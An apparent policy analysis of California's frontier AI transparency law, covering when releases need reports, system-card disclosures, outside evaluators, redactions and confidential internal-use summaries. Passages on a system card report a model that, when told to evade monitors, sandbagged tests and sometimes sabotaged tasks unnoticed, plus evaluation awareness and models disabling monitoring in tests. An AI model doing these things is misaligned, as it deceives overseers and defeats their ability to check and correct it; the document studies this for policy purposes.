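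Immature science is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all. Without knowing which biology test is best, the Legislature could still have kept the requirement to publish the reasons for each release, or SB 1047's rule that protocols be clear enough for an outsider to check. A general duty of reasonable care would go further and remove much of the incentive to make weak promises, but companies would often not know in advance whether they had met it.

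### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On August 21, 2026, about a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act. It had lobbied against the bill in 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI proposed new duties for developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

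These duties would go beyond disclosure and require companies to take particular precautions. A company could no longer satisfy the law by explaining that it does not monitor its models during training. But companies would keep most of their existing discretion. They would still choose their capability tests and thresholds, and could still release a model after a bad result. The monitoring duty, as OpenAI defined it, would also not cover some dangers, such as a model in training that helped an employee design a pathogen.

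Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, saying that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI. Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not afford such costs. This objection would be much weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, because a startup with revenues below $500 million would be exempt.

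OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. Politico reported, according to The Next Web, that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time and that neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson had responded to its questions. Mission Local's September article mentions OpenAI's call to strengthen the Act but no resulting amendment, which suggests lawmakers had not adopted the proposal, although the article does not report a vote. When it made the request, OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed.

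## Deciding whether a release is a new or substantially modified model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The text of the Act that AGORA reproduces defines "deploy" but not "new" or "substantially modified." Each large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so these developers set much of the standard for when they must report.

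### What counts as deployment

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." One customer is enough, whether or not they pay. Offering the model through a chatbot or a programming interface counts, and so does posting its weights for download. A company that lets only its own staff use a model has not deployed it, and separate rules cover the risks of internal use.

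The Act does not define "third party," so there is some doubt about whether a developer's corporate affiliates are third parties. A laboratory that gives a model to its parent company's 50,000 employees could argue that this is internal use, since the Act includes affiliates' revenue in the developer's total. But the parent is a separate legal person, and the Act combines affiliates for no other purpose.

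Sharing a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" is not deployment. Without this exception, outside evaluators could not test a model until the developer had published its report, even though a large developer's report must state the extent of their involvement.

The purpose has to concern the frontier model itself. A security firm that attacks the model and sends its findings to the developer is evaluating the model, while a bank that writes software with it is developing the software, even if the bank also reports faults in the model. A company trying out the model before buying it is harder to classify, because the company is evaluating the model but the developer gave it access in the hope of selling to it. The exception is about "making" a model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose is what counts.

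A long preview could stretch the exception. Suppose a developer gives 30 companies free access for three weeks, forbids them to use the model in live products and requires them to submit test results. That preview fits the exception well. But if, six months later, 3,000 companies are paying full price and running the model in their products, and the only evaluation left is a feedback form, the developer has effectively released the model.

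The Act does not limit how long a preview lasts or how many people take part, so the developer has to notice when evaluation stops being the main purpose. The EU code recommends a minimum of only 20 business days for evaluators, so a preview that runs for many months needs some other explanation. The report is due as soon as the purpose changes. The safest time to publish is before any customer starts relying on the model for ordinary work.

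### Who decides what is substantial

"New" is easier to interpret than "substantially modified." A model trained from scratch is new. On any sensible reading, so is one that a company used internally for a year before selling it. If an update takes a released model from 9.5 × 10^25 operations to 1.05 × 10^26, the updated version is the first to qualify as a frontier model, so the developer probably owes a report even if the update was small.

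It is less clear whether a company's own test for "substantially modified" is conclusive. The framework must describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures," and a company could argue that this leaves the decision to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill to prescribe no particular standards for disclosures, which lends that view some support.

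The stronger reading is that "substantially modified" has a meaning independent of the company's own test. The reporting duty is in a separate subdivision, which does not refer to that test, and it also binds smaller frontier developers, which need no framework. On this reading, a company whose framework called for a report only when an update doubled the training compute could follow that rule exactly and still break the law. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court of what "substantially" ordinarily means.

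Smaller frontier developers have to make the same judgment without a published test. The decision has smaller consequences for them, because their reports need only basic facts about the model and the civil penalty does not apply to them. A short written test, applied consistently to every release, would still make their decisions easier to defend.

### Developers' criteria

The May 2026 version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not use the term "substantially modified." The closest passage covers updates to model reports, which OpenAI treats as its California transparency reports. OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

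However, that passage applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Another passage provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. These evaluations help OpenAI decide whether to update a report, but the framework does not specify which results would require an update. OpenAI could argue that the two passages together describe its approach, but the Attorney General could reply that neither explains when a modification requires a report in California.

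Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework also summarized a proposal for federal legislation that the company had made earlier that year. Under the proposal, developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified." The announcement uses California's phrase without explaining it.

Revising a framework does not require a transparency report, but modifying a model may, even if the framework stays the same. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with the Act, provides for such revisions as models, their capabilities and their uses evolve.

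A developer could base its test on added compute, which is easy to check from its records. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines include an indicative compute threshold for modifications, but that this threshold mainly addresses fine-tuning. A compute test can miss important changes. Suppose a developer treats an update as substantial if it adds 10 percent to the model's training compute. An update of 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 adds less than 7 percent, so it would need no report, even if it doubled the model's success rate at breaking into computers.

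Measured gains in capability are closer to what the Act is about, but whether a report is due depends on the starting point. If a report is due when a score rises 10 points above the previous version's, five updates of 4 points each will raise it by 20 points without a report. If gains are measured from the last report instead, one is due at the third update, when the total reaches 12 points. OpenAI's European passage uses this starting point, because its test is whether capabilities have materially changed since the last update of the report.

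Another approach is to judge a change by its effect on risk. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's machinery rules, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one. Under a related EU rule, a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, counts as new and needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. The developer of a frontier model could check whether its last published assessment already covered the change. If it had tested the model with web access and reported the results, it would not need to publish another report when it later switched on web access. This is probably the best test for the Act, since it depends on whether the public already has the relevant information.

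### Common kinds of release

The table assumes that a large frontier developer is responsible for each release.

| Release | Is a report due? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A point upgrade with marked gains, such as GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Customers receive a much more capable model |
| One underlying model under two names, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, though one may be enough | The report should cover both sets of safeguards |
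| A preview for selected customers | Yes, if they use the model for ordinary work | The exception covers only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
| A cheaper distilled version | Only if it is itself a frontier model | The new model's own training compute |
| A new tool or higher reasoning setting on the same weights | Arguable | Whether the "model" includes more than its weights, and what the developer has already assessed |
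| Weaker safeguards on the same weights | Arguable, with a stronger case for a report | The same doubt about the "model," but a direct increase in risk |
| A model that only the company's own staff use | No | No third party has access |

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI test results in which GPT-5.3-Codex performed markedly better at coding than earlier models. A report was due whether it was a new model or a substantially modified one. The number in a model's name has no legal effect. A later version that only corrected formatting mistakes would not need a report.

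Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Mythos still meets the definition of deployment, because the organizations that Anthropic approves are third parties that use it for their own work.

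One report can reasonably cover both Fable and Mythos, since they share a model and a release date. But an assessment done only with Fable's safeguards in place would reveal little about the risks from Mythos. If Anthropic had released Mythos six months after Fable, it could have argued that the model itself was not new.

A developer can make a version of a model that is cheaper to run by distilling or compressing the original. A distilled model is a new model with its own compute total, which is often below the Act's threshold. Quantization compresses a model by storing its existing weights with less numerical precision. The quantized model keeps the original's compute total and remains a frontier model, but it needs a report only if the change is substantial. Lower precision can affect behavior, so the developer should at least check that the safeguards still work.

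The reporting rule does not cover a company's internal work on a model, however dangerous the model is. OpenAI's internal work on Astra, some of which it paused in August 2026, did not require a transparency report.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

The Act is ambiguous about whether a developer can modify a model without changing its weights. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, which is broad enough to include the instructions, filters and tools around the weights. It also describes a weight as a parameter "in a frontier model," which implies that a model includes more than its weights. But it also refers to combining a model "with other software," and a filter or search tool could easily count as other software.

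Hacker and Holweg's proposal for EU law separates substantial from insubstantial changes partly by type, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). It would treat standing instructions, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. Under that approach, adding a document search tool would not require a report, but removing a model's safeguards probably would.

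Developers have good reasons to treat weakened safeguards as a substantial modification. If a filter that stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests now stops 80 percent, the model will answer 200 of every 1,000 instead of 10. The model's abilities are the same, but users can obtain 20 times as much dangerous help, and the published report still describes the old filter.

New tools and higher reasoning settings vary more in how much they change what a model can do. A calculator changes little, while a tool that lets a model run programs on other computers could let it carry out an attack that it could otherwise only give advice about. A higher reasoning setting gives the model more computing power for each answer, which can improve its results without new training. There is little reason for another report if the developer's last one covered the model at that setting, but if it tested only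 the lower setting, the old results may understate what the model can do.

A rule limited to weight changes would also be easy to avoid. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies in the EU might stay below the threshold for a substantial modification by adapting a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning, even if the effect were the same. A California developer could likewise keep improving a released model with better instructions and tools, and argue that it had never modified the model.

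### Frequent updates

The Act's reporting rule suits a developer that finishes a model, assesses it and releases it, but many companies keep changing their models after release. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a system's behavior without a corresponding public disclosure. They also found that a model's name may not identify a fixed version. For example, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over 19 months.

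Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All nine used versioned model names in their APIs, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest because it named the fixed version it had tested, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions. The study covered only public disclosure, so the companies may have kept better records privately. Even so, outsiders who cannot tell that a model has changed are unlikely to notice a missing report.

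Fast releases also leave less time for assessment. If a full assessment takes six weeks and a company releases an update every two, it will release three more versions before it finishes assessing the first. The company could slow its releases or rely on older results, but the easiest option is to decide that no update substantially modifies the model.

The European rules allow some exceptions. Under its framework, OpenAI will not consider an update to a model report necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The EU code also lets companies skip outside evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer," according to Kodama and Chen. California has no exemption for a model that the developer will soon replace or for one that is safer than its predecessor. The report for any new or substantially modified model is due by the day of deployment.

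Abraham and Bucknall propose that a developer's duties depend on how its model has changed. The developer would have to fully re-evaluate the model after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, or if it gained a new dangerous ability. It would have to update the documentation after a measurable drift in behavior, and publicly log any change to the model's instructions, filters, tools or reasoning budget within a fixed period. Regulators would still have to choose the thresholds, and developers might tune their models to the tests. The log would be the most useful addition to California's rule, because outsiders could see changes that a developer had decided were too small to report.

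## Writing the transparency report for a release

When a release requires a transparency report, the developer has to decide how much to disclose. A frontier developer with revenues of $500 million or less can comply with half a page of basic facts. A large frontier developer must also summarize how it assessed the model's catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no minimum length or level of detail.

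### Contents and timing

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, every frontier developer must publish seven facts: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model under its framework
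- the results of those assessments
- the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

The report must appear "before, or concurrently with," deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, the day of the model's public release, which meets this rule. A company that released a model in the morning and posted its report that evening would have to argue that the two were concurrent.

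A developer can put the information in a larger document, such as a system card. If the card leaves out a required item, like the supported languages, the developer still has to publish it by the deadline.

The Act does not address later changes to a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on September 3. By September 29, according to the card's change log, OpenAI had added limitations to its alignment results, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and corrected health scores distorted by a faulty test setup. These revisions do not show that the original card was unlawful, but a developer that adds a required result only after release has missed the deadline for that result. A dated change log makes such a delay visible, though the Act does not require one.

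### The basic facts in Anthropic's card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards. The table shows where each of the seven facts appears.

| Required fact | Page | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Cover | anthropic.com |
| Means of contact | 12 | A link to its support page |
| Release date | Cover | September 1, 2026 |
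| Languages | 11 | The model is "multilingual," with quality that varies by language |
| Types of output | 11 | Text only |
| Intended uses | 2, 11 | General use for Fable; work by vetted users in the life sciences, and later in cybersecurity, for Mythos |
| Restrictions | 11–12 | Access rules for Mythos, and a link to the company's Usage Policy |

The entry for languages is the weakest. The Act requires "the languages supported," but someone who wants to use the model in Yoruba cannot tell from page 11 whether Anthropic supports it. The multilingual test results starting on page 199 don't settle this, because Anthropic may test the model in a language without supporting it. A list of supported languages would remove the doubt.

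Anthropic's card covers most of the restrictions by linking to a policy. The Act protects a developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document," and it is debatable whether a linked policy is part of the card. A company can also change the linked policy after release while the card stays the same. Summarizing the main restrictions in the card would avoid both problems.

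### The risk summaries in two cards

The next table compares how the two companies cover the additional items for large developers. OpenAI's page numbers come from the contents list of its PDF version.

| Required summary | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, pp. 17–18; automated AI research, p. 33; cyber, pp. 45–46 | Preparedness assessments, from p. 71; alignment, from p. 20 |
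| Results | Main conclusions, pp. 15–17; biology scores, from p. 19; cyber scores, from p. 46 | Main conclusions, from p. 4, including a "Critical" cyber rating |
| Third-party involvement | General approach, p. 13; AI research, pp. 40–42; cyber safeguards, from p. 57 | UK AI Security Institute, pp. 41 and 70; Apollo Research, p. 43 |
| Other steps under the framework | Filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the weights, p. 15 | Encrypted model files, monitoring and alignment checks before internal use, p. 7 |

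OpenAI gives Astra's cyber rating under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, so a reader checking compliance with the Act has to match that rating to the third cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic's biology results show how much readers can learn from a detailed report. The company's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

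| Test | Mythos 5.1's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a dangerous virus | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Questions about virology, some with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | The "low concern" level requires all 10 |
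| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 4 is comparable to a world-leading expert |

Anthropic also reports disagreement among its testers, which an average score would not have shown. Two chemistry experts considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a score of 0.

These scores were only part of the basis for the decision. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it fell short of CB-2, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company therefore released the model with safeguards for both known weapons and advanced biology research, and judged the remaining risk from known weapons to be low but not negligible. Stating these reasons lets a biologist who disagrees with the release see which judgment to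 challenge.

The card also lets readers find problems in the evidence. On page 15, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. On page 17, it says that several biology scores came from an earlier version without the usual safety training, because the ordinary version often refused to answer. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is a sensible way to measure ability, but readers need to know which version produced each score. The statement on page 15 may refer only to the summary of findings, but Anthropic could have made that clearer.

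OpenAI had a harder decision to explain, because Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems largely on its own. OpenAI based its case for release on stronger resistance to misuse, better alignment and a new system that monitors the model whenever a customer lets it use tools.

The same card also gives evidence against relying too heavily on monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI says it saw these failures largely in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding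 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. Readers may still disagree about the release, but the card gives them evidence on both sides.

### What a shorter report could omit

The risk and cyber sections of Anthropic's card take up 45 pages of a document of more than 200. Anthropic could arguably have covered all four required summaries in an invented passage like this:

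"We assessed the model for weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It may help people make known biological weapons, so we applied the safeguards our framework requires. It did not reach our threshold for new biological weapons. An outside organization also tested it."

Readers would learn the main conclusion about biology, but not the scores, the chemistry experts' disagreement, or the use of an earlier version. They also wouldn't learn that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

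The Attorney General could argue that a summary of results has to be specific enough for readers to understand them. In its findings, the Legislature called for "consistent and sufficient" reporting, which supports that reading. But the provision requiring the summary contains no such words, and a company could reply that a summary is supposed to leave out detail.

A short report could leave out other findings because the Act does not require them. On page 3 of the card, Anthropic reports that a version of the model without the usual safety training scored in the range for its framework's second tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test was too easy for current models and used simulated people. Manipulation alone is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, so Anthropic probably did not have to disclose this result. A developer can also omit tests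 it ran outside its framework, even if they concern weapons.

Even long cards leave out information that would help readers interpret the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic did report signs that this recognition had influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The Act requires a summary of the results but not an estimate of how misleading they might be.

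### Disclosing the work of outside evaluators

Large developers must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." The word "extent" suggests that a yes or no is not enough. A report should at least make clear whether outside evaluators assessed the whole model or only one risk, and whether they ran the tests themselves or reviewed the company's results. The Act does not expressly require developers to disclose the evaluators' names, their level of access, how much time they had or who paid them.

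SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator" either, although outside organizations contribute in different ways. Anthropic developed its two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, but a company that runs such tests itself still controls the result. A firm that only helped write the questions has probably not evaluated the model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's card on two other tests. One is based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the other, from an outside firm called Sequitur Research, measures how much simulated laboratory work the model can do alone. The academics supplied data, which is a much smaller role than judging the model's risks. A useful report would list separately who designed the tests, supplied the data, ran the tests and reviewed the results.

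The fullest recent disclosure comes from an evaluator, the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its testing of OpenAI's model before the November release. METR, which evaluates AI systems' ability to work autonomously, gave similar information about its test of Mythos 5.1 in an account it wrote for Anthropic's system card and also posted on its own website (METR, 2026).

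| | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biological misuse and safeguards | Ability to automate AI research |
| Access | Several versions, including one with no biological safeguards | The model through an API with its reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview |
| Time | First access October 26; final report to OpenAI November 13 | API access for 10 business days |
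| Independence | SecureBio controlled its methods; OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance | METR worked unpaid; Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Publication | Its own summary and technical report on December 2 | Its text in the card and on its website on September 1 |

The SecureBio account shows why details matter, because a statement that "outside experts tested the model" would not have revealed that their work changed it. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test of evading DNA screening, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the early result did not show what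 ordinary customers could obtain. But those filters can fail, and some trusted users may get access without them.

SecureBio published its findings 15 days after the release. The Act's deadline applies only to the developer, so an evaluator can publish its full findings after customers have started using the model. Readers can still use those findings to check whether the company's summary is complete.

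METR's disclosure that Anthropic could edit its text is as useful as its statement that the work was unpaid, because an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access, information and permission to publish. METR also had only ten business days, half of what the EU code recommends. It based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and earlier research, and ran only a few tests of its own.

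Three months earlier, METR had disclosed less in its summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) said it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received "a small amount" of additional information from Anthropic. It acknowledged that the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. But the summary does not open with the note on payment and editing rights that appears in the September version, which makes METR's independence harder to judge.

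The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has an example of much less detailed wording. After giving its own conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research, Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." The sentence doesn't name an evaluator or describe any tests. If it were a report's only reference to outside testing, readers could not tell whether an experienced team had spent three weeks with the model or a consultant had spent an afternoon reading the company's results. It might still satisfy the Act, since it gives some indication of what the outsiders did.

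The date of an evaluation and the model version it tested also matter. METR (2026) made the observations in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card on September 23, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early." Anthropic published the card on November 9, four days after METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. METR gives the September date and directs readers to the newer assessment. Without that note, readers could have mistaken a September conclusion for METR's latest view.

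A developer could cover most of this in one paragraph by stating who each evaluator was, which model version and risks it tested, when it had access, who paid, who could edit the findings, and whether the evaluator may publish its own account. This information would not normally reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. If details of the tests would do either, the developer can redact them.

### Redacting a report

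A developer may redact documents it publishes under the Act's disclosure section when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It could remove the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, but not a poor test score merely because the score is embarrassing or might alarm customers.

The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. "We removed two paragraphs of laboratory instructions that could help someone make a weapon" would meet that duty. "We removed sensitive material" probably would not, because it doesn't identify the type of information or the danger of publishing it. The developer may say less about a security flaw if even a general description could help an attacker.

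The developer has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act does not specify when that period starts, though the natural reading is the date of publication. The Act also does not require the developer to send the unredacted information to the state, so officials would normally have to request it during an investigation.

These rules cover information that a developer removes from a document, but not information it never included. Suppose one company publishes 20 pages of biology results and blacks out two paragraphs, while another writes a single sentence about the same tests. Only the first company has to explain its redactions and keep the redacted text, even though it disclosed far more. A company that wants to avoid explaining what it withholds therefore has a reason to write a shorter summary.

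Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a redacted safety document, and page 15 discusses the scope of redactions. Anthropic publishes these reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Act's redaction rules do not clearly apply. But on page 15 of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic refers readers to that report for the reasons the risk from known chemical and biological weapons is low but "not negligible." If Anthropic relied on the report for part of a required summary, the Attorney General could argue that the redaction rules applied to that part.

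Anthropic also gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report that METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redacted passages weaken the public conclusion, but the Act does not require developers to arrange such a check.

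## Sending internal-use risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services

A developer must produce a transparency report when it gives a model to a third party. By then its own staff may have been using the model for months, and some models never reach a customer. For this internal use, the Act requires large frontier developers to send a confidential summary of any risk assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

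### Why internal use matters

A company's strongest model is often unavailable to outsiders. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to use more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. This gap may widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

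Models may also run with fewer safeguards inside a company. OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity before the July test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that Anthropic did not notice for almost a year. The article also reports that Anthropic has an internal model called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. If Model 2 stays in-house, Anthropic will never have to publish a transparency report for it.

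An AI agent used inside a laboratory may also have access to training code and monitoring systems that customers cannot reach. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its production systems. A flaw in that code, whether accidental or deliberate, could weaken the safeguards on the next model.

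METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies took part voluntarily, since the Act does not require them to let outsiders examine their internal use of AI.

### What a developer must send, and when

The Act requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and gives it to Cal OES in writing. The text does not require the agency to agree to that schedule, although Kodama and Chen describe it as "arranged with" the agency. The Attorney General could still argue that a schedule was unreasonable. A company that started using a stronger model internally every two months would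 struggle to defend sending a summary every two years, though a yearly summary would be easier to defend.

The statutory sentence ends "with written updates, as appropriate." This phrase could require a company to update its summary if it learns something important between reporting dates, or only to tell Cal OES when its schedule changes. The phrase directly follows the clause about the schedule, which favors the second reading. On that reading, a company on a yearly schedule could discover a serious danger in February and not mention it in a summary until December.

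The duty covers "any assessment," so in one respect it is broader than the duty for transparency reports, which covers only assessments under the company's framework. A company could not leave out a worrying internal study just because its framework didn't call for one. The phrase also isn't limited to assessments by the company's own staff. If an outside evaluator studied the danger from a company's internal agents and gave the company its findings, the company would arguably have to summarize those too.

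The Act does not define "internal use." Writing software with an unreleased model clearly qualifies. A safety test is less certain, but an agent that works for days with tools and network access can do the same damage whether its developer calls the work a test or a project. It is also unclear whether use by contractors counts. Giving them a model mainly to help develop it is not deployment, so if their work is not internal use either, neither the duty to report on deployed models nor the duty to report on internal use would cover it.

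### When there is nothing to summarize

The Act does not specify what a summary must contain. A company might send 20 pages of results, or two sentences stating that it assessed its models and found the risk acceptable. The Act also does not directly require an assessment. Read alone, the provision would allow a company that never examined its internal use to send nothing.

Arnold and Llerena warn about this kind of rule in general. If a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

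The framework duty partly closes the gap, because a company must keep any promise it makes in its framework about assessing internal use. The table shows how the two duties apply together to some invented companies.

| What the framework promises | What the company does | Is a summary due? | Has the company broken the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment before staff use a new model widely | Skips the assessment | No | Yes, by breaking its framework |
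| The same | Does the assessment but sends nothing | Yes | Yes, by failing to send a required document |
| Assessments "where appropriate" | Does none for a year | No | Hard to prove |
| Assessments only of whether models evade oversight | Does those and sends a summary | Yes, and it sent one | Only if the framework is itself inadequate |
| Nothing about internal use | Does no assessment | No | Yes, because the framework omits a required subject |

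A framework that excluded internal use entirely would be hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a framework, since the catastrophic risks a framework must address include those from a developer's own use of a model. The third and fourth rows show the more realistic problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both cover internal use only in part, and promises like these let a company assess less often, or examine fewer dangers, without clearly breaking the law.

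Cal OES also cannot easily tell why a company has sent nothing in a quarter. The company may have done no assessment, chosen a longer schedule or ignored the law. Only a longer schedule would leave a record with the agency, because the company must communicate it in writing. Requiring companies to report that they had done no assessment would take them a few minutes and help the state decide which ones to question.

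Companies have their own reasons to assess internal risks, including protecting their weights and avoiding damage to others. An assessment can also alert the state to an event that the incident rules don't cover. According to Pho, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. But if OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from using the models involved internally, it would still have to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment.

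### How Cal OES receives and protects the summaries

Cal OES coordinates California's response to earthquakes, fires and other emergencies. It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which handles submissions under the Act. The center's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page quotes the statute's sentence on summaries in full but adds no template or list of required contents. The form inside the portal could have additional requirements.

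The Act requires Cal OES to protect the summaries from unauthorized access and restrict them to personnel with a "specific need to know." The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one by filing a request.

It is reasonable to keep these summaries secret because a candid one might describe an unreleased model, a weakness in the company's security or a way around its monitoring. A leak could help competitors or thieves. If the Legislature had kept the July 2025 bill's requirement to publish these assessments, companies would have had a strong reason to leave out the most useful details.

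It is less clear whether Cal OES may share a summary with other officials. The Act expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and employee warnings to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it gives no such power for internal-use summaries. A court could treat the omission as deliberate, because the same section expressly mentions the summaries when it sets out their confidentiality. Cal OES could reply that nothing in the Act forbids sharing, and that a biosecurity specialist in another department can also have a specific need to know. That argument would be much weaker for sending a summary to the whole Legislature.

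A summary might disclose that an unreleased model could disable its developer's monitoring in tests designed to prompt it to do so. That result would probably not be a reportable incident, since the Act excludes deception in evaluations meant to elicit it. Federal security agencies might want to know about the result, but Cal OES would have no clear authority to tell them.

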